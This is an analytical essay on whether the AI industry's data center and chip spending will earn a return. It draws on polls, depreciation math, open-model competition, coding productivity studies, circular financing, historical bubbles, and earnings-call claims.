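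Some groups view AI favorably. In a January survey of voters, 26% said that AI had helped them personally, 20% that it had harmed them, and 53% that it had not made much difference, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026). Among fathers, 46% said it had helped. In the ABC News poll, 57% of Republicans called AI good for them personally, and 51% thought it was good for society. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 52% of people in households earning more than $200,000 were very or somewhat excited about AI, compared with 35% of all adults.

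Surveys of young people give mixed results. In the Fox News poll, 45% of voters under 30 said AI had helped them, while 28% said it had harmed them. Yet 65% of Americans under 30 called AI bad for society in the ABC News poll, a higher share than in any older group, and Gallup found the largest rise in negative views among them. The surveys took place nine months apart, and opinion may have worsened in that time. People can also find AI useful for their own work and worry about what it will do to everyone else's.

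Data centers are more popular in polls when the question attaches conditions to them. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026) reports that voters supported data centers powered by clean energy by 25 points, in a web survey of 5,428 people from January 30 to February 3. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, so it had an interest in that result. In a June memo for the same group, Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) called voters' views "deeply fluid". The EPIC poll, which was not run by a campaign group, fits the same pattern. In that poll, 73% wanted data centers to pay for upgrades to the electricity grid, more than the 62% who wanted to limit new ones, so some people's objection seems to be about who pays.

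### Why so many respondents were "very" concerned

Haystack's total of about 70% concerned is in line with these surveys, so only its large share of "very concerned" answers needs explaining. The table below shows the two strongest answers in several surveys. The last column gives the top answer's share of the two combined. The table includes a July 17–19 survey of 2,202 registered voters that the polling company Morning Consult ran for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), and a March question from Gallup (2026) on how much people worried about the environmental impact of AI data centers.

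| Survey | Subject | Top answer | Second answer | Top answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haystack News | AI spending and its payoff | 55% | 14.5% | 79% |
| EPIC | data centers and electricity prices | 63% | 21% | 75% |
| ARI | data centers and electricity bills | 53% | 24% | 69% |
| Gallup | environmental impact of data centers | 46% | 24% | 66% |
| ARI | noise from data centers | 42% | 31% | 58% |
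| Issues & Insights | a rise in one's own electricity bill | 41% | 34% | 55% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | AI as a threat to human survival | 38% | 35% | 52% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | AI in general | 38% | 42% | 48% |

EPIC's top figure probably combines "extremely" and "very" concerned, which would make it higher. Gallup used the labels "a great deal" and "a fair amount". Only the ARI, Issues & Insights and Quinnipiac surveys used the same two labels as Haystack.

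The type of question clearly affects the answers. They are most evenly divided when people are asked about AI as a whole, and majorities are largest when people are asked about a specific harm from data centers. ARI's respondents judged statements such as "Data centers introduce industrial noise and disrupt neighborhoods", which present the harm as a fact. Haystack's question also named a specific harm, so ARI's 69% on electricity bills is a fairer benchmark for it than Quinnipiac's 48%. Haystack's figure is still 10 points higher than ARI's.

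The audience could account for the rest. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 14% of adults said they knew a great deal about AI. Among them, 50% were very concerned and 29% somewhat concerned, a ratio of 1.7 to 1, which is about 1.9 times the ratio of 0.9 to 1 for all adults. Multiplying ARI's ratio on electricity bills, 2.2 to 1, by 1.9 gives about 4.2 to 1, slightly more than Haystack's 3.8 to 1. This calculation is rough because it relies on about 200 people, whose percentages have a margin of error of around 9 points. It also assumes that viewers who answer a news app's question about AI spending resemble people who think they know a lot about AI, which seems reasonable if interest in the subject led them to answer.

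Some of the intensity is surely real. In the ABC News poll, 17% said AI was extremely bad for society and only 2% said it was extremely good. In Gallup's survey, two-thirds of those who opposed a local data center did so strongly. But strong feelings about AI or a local data center are easier to explain than strong feelings about the industry's returns, on which a quarter of YouGov's respondents had no opinion. Haystack's question and audience are enough to produce a result like this one, even if Americans care less about the payoff than about their electricity bills.

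The answers of the other 21% of Haystack's respondents would help to test this explanation. If most of them chose something like "not concerned at all", nearly all the answers would fall at the two ends of the scale, as expected when mainly people with firm opinions respond. In Quinnipiac's March poll, only 8% were not concerned at all. If most of the 21% were unsure, the figure would be close to YouGov's 25%, and Haystack's respondents would look more like the rest of the country.

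## The case that the spending will exceed its payoff

People can worry about the returns on AI spending without knowing much about the industry's finances, but investors and economists who share the worry give more specific reasons. Some concern the private payoff, such as how quickly chips age and how far competition will push prices down. Others concern the social payoff, because the losses could reach people who never chose to invest.

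### How long the chips stay valuable

Most of the money in a data center goes into equipment that ages much faster than the building. Krugman quotes the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that computing hardware and related systems make up roughly two-thirds of the cost of a large AI training campus, with the facility and its power supply making up the rest. If the same split applied to the $650 billion that four companies planned to spend in 2026, about $430 billion would go to hardware.

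The yearly depreciation on that hardware depends on how long a company assumes it will last. It is about $72 billion if the assumed life is six years and about $144 billion if it is three. Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that large technology companies were assuming too long a life, which made their profits look too high. The companies disagree about the right number. In early 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

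How fast a chip's earnings fall matters more than accounting choices, which don't change how much cash the chip brings in. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and earns $12,000 in its first year, after electricity and other running costs. If newer chips push its earnings down by 30% a year, it pays for itself in just under four years and has earned about $35,300 after six. If its earnings fall by 40% a year, it has earned only $28,600 after six years and never quite recovers its cost.

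The best reply to Burry is that an old chip can still do useful work. A company can move it from training new models to answering simple requests, and while computing power is scarce, someone will probably rent it. This is a good reason to expect more than three years of use. But it depends on computing power staying scarce, and a glut would probably reduce demand most for the oldest chips.

### Cheaper rivals

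The revenue from a chip also depends on what people will pay for the models that run on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only through those companies or their partners. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If an open-weight model is nearly as good as a closed one, the closed model's owner may have to cut its price or lose customers.

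Open-weight models now trail closed ones by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3 the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January on its index of capabilities. The lag used to be longer. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, more than a year after its release.

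Open models are also cheaper. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the leading closed model, at 60% of the price. A closed developer that cut its price to match would need to sell 67% more to keep the same revenue. Mozilla promotes open software, so it has an interest in the comparison, but it took the prices from the vendors' price lists.

These lags may understate the advantage of closed models on difficult work. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on tests whose data is private. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at 6 to 7 months. A bank that wants the strongest available defense may pay for a half-year lead, but a company that uses AI to sort invoices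 has little reason to. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts a similar division, with open models taking a growing share of repetitive tasks and closed developers perhaps pulling ahead elsewhere by training on user feedback.

Price competition threatens AI developers more than data center owners. Cloud companies can still rent chips to whoever runs an open model, and lower prices may lead people to use AI much more. But the owners are also at risk, because the developers are among their largest customers. A developer that can charge a high price for only a few months after each release may struggle to pay for computing that it has promised to rent for years.

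### Whether better algorithms reduce the need for hardware

A skeptic could also argue that the industry is buying more computing power than it needs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of the computation used had typically been too high.

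Some of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall capabilities.

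Performing 10²⁶ operations might cost roughly $140 million, a tiny share of $650 billion. This assumes a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which would need about 69 million hours, and a rent of $2 an hour. Real training is often less efficient, so the true cost could be several times higher. The largest Claude models may also have needed more than 10²⁶ operations. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" Claude models.

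Anthropic's spending on computing has nonetheless risen very quickly, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Ten training runs at $140 million each would cost $1.4 billion, less than 4% of its current annual computing spending. Most of the computing therefore probably goes to other things, mainly research experiments and serving customers.

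Experiments are one reason why Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by testing ideas, and the tests need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

where labor includes work by AI systems. If AI quadruples the effective labor and the number of chips stays the same, progress is about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples its research compute, progress is four times as fast. The exponents are only estimates, but any model in which the two inputs depend on each other would give a company with better AI researchers a reason to buy more chips.

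Some algorithms also help mainly at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and 4 in a very large one. Customers can also use extra computing after training ends. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes how some models keep improving on a task as they are given more computing.

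Kaplan's figures therefore do little to show that the chips will stand idle, but they are more useful to skeptics as evidence about competition. If a company can train a leading model for a few hundred million dollars, many rivals can afford to try, and a lead based on algorithms may disappear when others discover the same methods. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That advantage would be valuable until competitors matched it.

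### More code, but not much more software

Demand for computing will last only if customers get enough from AI to keep paying. Software is the best place to check whether they do, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

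The gains were very large at the first stage and shrank at nearly every stage after it. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
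| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

In other words, coding activity rose by 180% as measured by commits, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage that gives the two equal weight, the standard formula is

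output = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the code coming in and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Raising A to 2.8 increases output by 24%. Raising it without limit increases output by only 26%, because reviewers can't keep up. But if better tools also made the reviewers twice as productive, output would rise to about 2.3 times its original level.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck in records from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. The two studies used different data and methods, so the pattern is less likely to be specific to GitHub.

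Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

If a developer costs an employer $150,000 a year, a 30% increase in useful output would still be worth far more than a tool that costs a few thousand dollars. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be. And the researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. In the meantime, the risk is that AI companies' revenue will grow before anyone has checked what customers are getting for their money, because the companies often charge for the amount of computing used. A customer who later finds 17 times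 as much code but only 30% more releases may decide to buy less.

### Suppliers that finance their own customers

Some of the industry's sales are also less informative than they look, because the seller supplied the buyer's money. This is circular financing. In a small invented example, it works as follows:

1. A chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer and receives shares in return.
2. The developer spends the $10 billion on renting computing from a cloud company.
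3. The cloud company spends $8 billion of that on chips from the same chipmaker.
4. The chipmaker, whose chips cost $2 billion to produce, reports $8 billion in sales and $6 billion in profit.

The cloud company and the chipmaker have now reported $18 billion in combined sales, although no one outside the loop has paid anything. The chipmaker has $4 billion less cash than it started with (−10 + 8 − 2), plus shares in the developer. If investors assume the chipmaker's $6 billion profit will recur every year and value the company at 25 times its profits, the loop has added $150 billion to the company's market value.

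The chipmaker's investment pays off only if the developer's customers pay the developer enough to rent the computing again next year. Otherwise, the shares lose their value, the orders stop and the $150 billion can disappear. The chipmaker then loses as an investor and as a seller at the same time, which is why these deals make a downturn worse.

For example, in September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against the energy company Enron before it collapsed, asked that autumn why sellers would need to subsidize buyers if demand for computing were really unlimited.

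One answer to concerns about circular financing is that buyers can lack cash even when demand is strong. Carmakers lend to people who buy their cars, and most of those buyers repay them. A young AI company may have millions of users and still be unable to pay for a data center years before it opens. The owner of the chips can also rent them to someone else, whoever paid for them. Circular financing is therefore a reason to discount reported sales and look instead at how much money comes from customers outside the loop, but it doesn't show that those customers are missing.

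### Railways and fiber

Supplier financing also played a part in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Lucent, which made network equipment, agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telephone and internet company that was buying its products. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001.

The larger mistake was about demand. People at the telecom company WorldCom claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it by about 2,000 in three years. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year, which would multiply it by 8. Demand was growing fast, but companies had laid fiber-optic cable for much faster growth. Much of the cable lay unused for years, and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002.

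Railroads are the older comparison. Builders laid track across the United States after the Civil War, and in 1873 Jay Cooke's bank, which had been financing the Northern Pacific Railway, failed and set off a financial panic. The trains kept running, and farmers and passengers gained a great deal from them, but many of the original investors did not. Krugman cites estimates by Van Nieuwerburgh suggesting that the AI boom will be by far the biggest investment boom in American history, well ahead of the railroads, although much of that spending is still only projected.

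In *Why aren't Americans partying like it's 1999?* (2025), Krugman wrote of another technology-driven stock bubble. He was more cautious in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (2026), where he called AI "certainly not a passing fad" and left open whether the rush to build data centers is a bubble.

The clearest difference from the fiber boom is that AI companies are short of capacity. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, describes computing power as scarce and expects the two developers to outbid other buyers. This scarcity is good evidence against a glut today, but weaker evidence about the data centers that will open in two or three years, because developers could also pay for some of their bids with investors' money.

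Fiber and railway track last for decades, so later owners could buy them cheaply from bankrupt companies and put them to use. After an AI crash, the buildings and power connections would remain useful, but much of the hardware could be out of date before demand recovered. Society might then get less from the failed investment than it did from fiber and railways.

### Borrowed money

How far the losses spread would depend largely on who had lent the money. Suppose a company builds a $10 billion data center with $2 billion of its own and $8 billion from lenders, and the site turns out to be worth $6 billion. If the lenders have a claim only on the data center, the company loses its $2 billion and the lenders lose $2 billion of their $8 billion. If the lenders include insurers and pension funds, some of that loss would fall on savers who had no part in the project.

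Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel took this worry much further on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, expects total capital spending on AI to exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade. They discussed whether the borrowing could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt countries that gain little from AI and bring down the shares of companies outside the industry. This extreme scenario does not require AI to fail, because even very profitable data centers could make borrowing more expensive for everyone else.

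The largest technology companies are unusually safe borrowers, which limits the danger. A company with large profits from advertising or office software can repay a loan even if a data center fails, though it doesn't have to if the loan is backed only by the data center. Specialist firms that own little besides the chips they rent out are much riskier. Overbuilding also does less damage when shareholders bear most of the loss. The telecom crash destroyed much wealth, but the recession of 2001 was mild compared with the one that followed the losses on mortgage debt in 2008.

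### Krugman's argument about interest rates and jobs

Krugman argued on September 30 that the boom already harms ordinary Americans more than it helps them. He wrote that corporations have never spent so much to create so few jobs, and that their spending has played a major role in "soaring interest rates". His complaint is about the payoff to society, so higher profits for AI companies would not address it.

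The effect on interest rates is plausible but hard to measure. Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said that strong investment may have raised the neutral rate, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows the economy, above its pre-pandemic level. MishTalk quotes her adding that this could reverse once AI's productivity gains arrive. AI investment is also not the only influence on rates. In *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, published in February, Krugman himself pointed to inflation that remained above the Federal Reserve's 2% target. Even a modest effect matters to a household, since an extra half a percentage point on a 30-year, $400,000 mortgage at 6% adds about $130 a month.

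Krugman shows that employment in the official category that includes data centers has fallen since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This is weak evidence, because the category covers other activities that could have shrunk while data centers hired. His argument about construction is better. Spending on nonresidential building has been roughly flat under President Trump despite the boom, which he attributes to construction being a small share of a data center's cost. Most of the hardware is imported, so spending on it creates few jobs in American factories.

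Goldman Sachs gives a more favorable figure, estimating that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). This estimate and Krugman's chart could both be right, because the chart covers all nonresidential building, and growth in data centers could have offset a decline in factories and offices. In that case, construction would have been weaker without the data centers.

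But 319,000 jobs are only about 0.2% of American employment. Spending of $650 billion works out to about $2 million per job, although the true cost per American job is lower because some of the money goes to other countries. Many of the jobs will end when the buildings are finished. Krugman is right that this is a small number of jobs for such a large investment, but "hardly any jobs" is too strong.

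### What a closed data center would leave behind

Alli Finn of the AI Now Institute warned of stranded assets and believes the industry has "rigged the game" so that communities would have to pay for them if the bubble burst.

Suppose a utility spends $500 million on power lines and a substation for one data center, and plans to recover $25 million a year for 20 years. If the data center closes after five years, $375 million has not been recovered. If the utility spreads that over a million other customers, each owes $375. If the data center's owner had agreed to pay for at least 15 years, the unrecovered amount would be $125 million, or $125 per customer.

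So a town or utility can avoid the outcome Finn describes by insisting on better terms before construction starts. But a promise to pay for 15 years is worth little if the company goes bankrupt in the fifth, and that is most likely in a crash, which is the case Finn has in mind. A deposit, or a guarantee from a richer parent company, would protect ratepayers better than the promise alone.

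## The case that the spending will pay off

Most people who argue that AI spending will earn a return work for the companies doing the spending. They made their case in 2026 on earnings calls, where executives present quarterly results and answer analysts' questions. These executives have reason to sound confident, because they own shares and need investors to keep financing the construction. But they can also see what customers are ordering, and shareholders can sue them for false statements about present demand. American law gives forecasts more protection, so their reports about 2026 deserve more trust than their predictions for the 2030s.

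### More demand than computing

The main argument that the spending will pay off is that customers want more computing than anyone can supply. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers are "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). In July, Pichai credited demand for AI with raising Google's cloud revenue by 82% in a year (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). By October the growth rate was 103% (Xinhua, 2026, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*), and growth had also sped up at Amazon and Microsoft.

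Part of the shortage is physical. Microsoft spent less than it had planned in the third quarter because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. Mark Zuckerberg expects Meta to run out of electricity before it runs out of projects worth paying for, according to Heatmap, an energy news site. If he is right, the lack of power will keep companies from building far too much, but only until power plants and transmission lines catch up. Many delayed data centers could then open at about the same time.

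The shortage may not last until the next data centers open, but Amazon already has orders for future years. Its backlog of services that customers have ordered but not yet received is $578 billion, according to 鲍 (2026) in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. That is about three years of revenue for Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division, at the current rate.

The backlog's value depends on whether customers can meet their commitments. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing, according to *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026). If Amazon counts all of this, Anthropic, a young company, accounts for almost a fifth of the backlog. Amazon has also invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $15 billion more, so some of the money Anthropic spends could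 come from Amazon.

### Whether the price is high enough

Shortages can also come from low prices. Suppose a cloud company owns 100 chips, and each costs $2.50 an hour to buy and run over its life. If the company rents them out at $2 an hour, customers want 150, so there is a shortage, but the company loses 50 cents an hour on every chip. At $3, customers want only 100, so the shortage ends and the company earns 50 cents an hour on each chip. If it kept the price at $2 and bought 50 more chips to meet demand, its loss would grow from $50 an hour to $75.

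A company might charge too little because it wants to take customers from rivals, or because it signed long contracts before computing became scarce. AI developers can cause the same problem by using investors' money to sell their models below cost. The low prices attract more users, so the developers need more chips than they could otherwise afford.

The evidence on prices mostly favors the optimists, at least for the cloud companies. Hood said that prices for high-quality models had come in above expectations (格隆汇, *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩*, 2026). Google's cloud division roughly tripled its operating income in a year while its revenue doubled, which is hard to explain if the company was renting out its new chips at a loss. Jassy said that Amazon's operating margins on AI were "rapidly improving" (Millward, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, 2026).

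Prices for using models through Amazon may have fallen, though. Bedrock, Amazon's service offering models from several developers, processed nearly 17 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text used to measure AI use) as a year earlier, while Fortune 500 companies' spending on it rose nearly sevenfold. If other customers' spending grew at the same rate, the average price of a token fell by about 60%. That would not reduce profit margins if the cost of producing a token fell just as fast.

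Profits may also look better now than they will later. A chip usually earns the most when it is new, but companies tend to spread its depreciation evenly over its life. In *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* (Wheatley, 2026), the Investing.com analyst Thomas Monteiro notes that AI spending had previously hurt only the cash flow of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but began to reduce its profits as well in the third quarter. He expects the pressure to grow as depreciation rises.

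### Better models and more valuable work

Optimists also expect each generation of models to do more valuable work. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the fastest way to multiply two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps, which Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

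Longer tasks can be worth disproportionately more, because someone has to check the work, and checking can take a smaller share of the time on a longer task. A programmer who costs $150,000 a year costs about $600 a day. An AI model that completes a five-minute task saves about $6 of the programmer's time, or nothing if checking the result also takes five minutes. If it completes a day's work and the check takes an hour, it saves about $525. Even if it succeeded only half the time, the average saving would be about $225 per attempt.

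But customers' savings don't automatically become revenue for the companies selling AI. Jassy expects that six to eight models will be able to handle at least 95% of workloads within two to three years. A customer who can buy the same day's work from eight companies won't pay anything close to $525 for it, and the price will tend to fall toward the cost of the computing. That would hurt model developers more than cloud companies, though Amazon would also be hurt because it owns part of Anthropic.

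Some achievements bring in almost nothing directly. The Navier–Stokes prize would come to about $1.14 for each of the 880,000 hours the agents worked, and anyone can now build on the published proof for free. The results may still attract customers who want the same ability applied to their own problems, but those customers would need similar problems and money to spend on them.

### A company that ordered twice the output

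A better test is to look at an ordinary business that pays for AI and measures the result. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

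The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

AI was probably not responsible for the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with colleagues' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its previous level by April 2026. Only about 12% came when a developer first used the tools, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods put the average effect at about 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

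The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because developers cannot revert a change for a fault that nobody has noticed, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% while the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

The study's most encouraging finding for AI companies is that spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The tool looks cheap compared with developers' pay under either estimate of how much AI raised output. If a developer costs $12,500 a month and AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would have been, the tool produced about 14 extra pull requests a month at roughly $61 each. Without AI, each would have cost about $410 in pay. If AI raised output by 14%, an extra pull request would cost about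 $160, compared with $320 in pay.

This calculation leaves out the reviewers' time and treats every pull request as equally useful. He and colleagues say that their data do not show the value of the added code, and Demirer and colleagues found that large increases in coding led to much smaller increases in released software. The company was also an unusually good setting for AI because it put no limit on what developers could spend and many of its projects were new. Output rose by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, although this difference could be due to chance. A bank with decades-old software might gain much less.

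Spending per pull request also rose more than tenfold over those nine months. If spending keeps growing much faster than output, even satisfied customers will eventually set a budget.

### The cost of investing too little

Jassy also argues that Amazon has to invest to keep its lead. Customers who store their data with a cloud company tend to run AI there too, and then buy more storage and ordinary computing. A cloud company that runs out of AI chips could therefore lose much more than its AI sales.

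Amazon (2026) reported that AWS's revenue had reached an annual rate of $184 billion. Jassy expects it to grow by about 40% in each of the next two years and to pass $1 trillion within five to ten years. Reaching $1 trillion in five years would take 40% growth every year, while reaching it in ten would take about 14% a year after the first two. The slower growth is far more plausible, but Amazon would have to wait longer to earn back what it is spending now.

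A company can be right that it must invest even if the industry loses money. Suppose two cloud companies each earn $20 billion from existing customers, and each can spend $30 billion on new data centers. If only one builds, it earns $60 billion before construction costs, and the other earns $5 billion. If both build, they share the new demand and each earns $40 billion before construction costs. The table shows what each company has left after paying for any construction.

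| | B builds | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | A: $10 billion, B: $10 billion | A: $30 billion, B: $5 billion |
| **A holds back** | A: $5 billion, B: $30 billion | A: $20 billion, B: $20 billion |

Company A does better by building, whether or not B builds. If B builds, A ends up with $10 billion by building and $5 billion by not building. If B doesn't build, A ends up with $30 billion by building and $20 billion by not building. The same is true for B, so both build, and each ends up with $10 billion, half of what it would have had if neither had built. They can't easily agree to hold back, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit supply.

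The conclusion depends on two of the invented numbers. If demand grew enough for both companies to build and each earn more than $50 billion before costs, the spending would pay off for both. If a company that held back could keep $15 billion instead of $5 billion, it would do better to let its rival build alone. Fast cloud growth is some evidence for the larger market. Jassy expects most customers to use several models, which suggests that a company with a weaker model of its own would not lose everything, though moving large amounts of data to another cloud company is still expensive.

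Spending plans rose during 2026, which could be a response to demand, a race between the companies, or both. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* gave a range of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026, "to meet customer demand". By October, Alphabet had raised the range to $195 billion to $205 billion and expected to spend more than $300 billion in 2027. Amazon raised its plan, which includes robots and satellites, from $200 billion to $220 billion. Microsoft planned to spend about $170 billion and Meta as much as $145 billion, which brought the four companies' plans for 2026 to between $730 billion and $740 billion, more than the estimates from the spring.

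The companies are also running short of cash to pay for their AI spending. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Alphabet's and Meta's were negative in the third quarter, and Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year. Microsoft expects its free cash flow to stay positive through June 2027. These companies can afford to borrow, and negative cash flow is normal while a business is building quickly. But the spending now depends partly on lenders, who may be less patient than the executives.

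### How much someone could reuse

If demand for AI falls short, a new owner could fill the buildings with newer chips or ordinary servers. Jassy estimates that about 85% of global IT spending still goes to equipment on customers' premises, and he expects much of it to move to the cloud over 10 to 20 years.

Reuse protects only a small part of the money, though. Hood said that about three-quarters of Microsoft's $45.2 billion in capital expenditure in the third quarter went to short-lived assets, such as chips. The rest, about $11 billion, went to assets that could last for decades. A $10 billion project with the same split would spend $7.5 billion on chips and $2.5 billion on its building. If the chips became worthless and the building sold for 80% of its cost, the owner would recover only $2 billion.

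The same figure is somewhat reassuring for investors. A company that spends most of its money on chips can cut back quickly by ordering fewer, whereas one that has started building a power plant has to finish it or abandon it.

### Gains that users keep

AI could also be worth building even if investors lose money on it, because it may be worth more to its users than they pay for it. Economists call this difference consumer surplus.

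Suppose a company spends $9 billion on a data center to offer an AI service and has no other costs. Over the data center's life, the service is worth $600 each to 10 million people, $400 each to another 10 million and $200 each to a further 10 million. The company has to charge everyone the same price.

| Price | Users | Value to users | Users pay | Users' gain | Seller's result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
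| $600 | 10 million | $6 billion | $6 billion | $0 | −$3 billion | −$3 billion |
| $400 | 20 million | $10 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion | −$1 billion | +$1 billion |
| $200 | 30 million | $12 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion | −$3 billion | +$3 billion |

The company loses money at every price. It loses least at $400, where users gain twice as much as the company loses. If the threat of competition pushed the price down to $200, society would gain more even though the company would lose more. The price competition that worries investors could therefore benefit everyone else.

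But competition between cloud companies can waste money, even when customers love the product, if it leads companies to build the same thing twice. If a second company also spent $9 billion and the two shared the same 30 million users at $200, the service would still be worth $12 billion but would now cost $18 billion, so society would lose $6 billion. These totals exclude costs to other people, such as higher electricity bills.

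Consumer surplus from AI is probably large, because so many people use it without paying. Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion users. If the free service were worth an average of $5 a month to each of them, which is only a guess, they would gain $60 billion a year. Google can recover some of that value through advertising, but most of it would not show up in Alphabet's revenue.

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2% of the total gains from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. The 2% counts only profit beyond a normal return on investment, so it doesn't mean that they lost money. The estimate suggests that investors who expect to keep much of AI's value will be disappointed, even if the technology does everything they hope.

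Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve and does not sell computing, expects a broad gain from AI. *Shortage of Capital* (The Transcript, 2026) quotes him calling AI "a positive supply shock in the medium term", meaning it will let the economy produce more. He added that AI is raising demand before it raises supply. This resembles Krugman's complaint that households face higher interest rates now, although Warsh is more confident that the benefits will follow.

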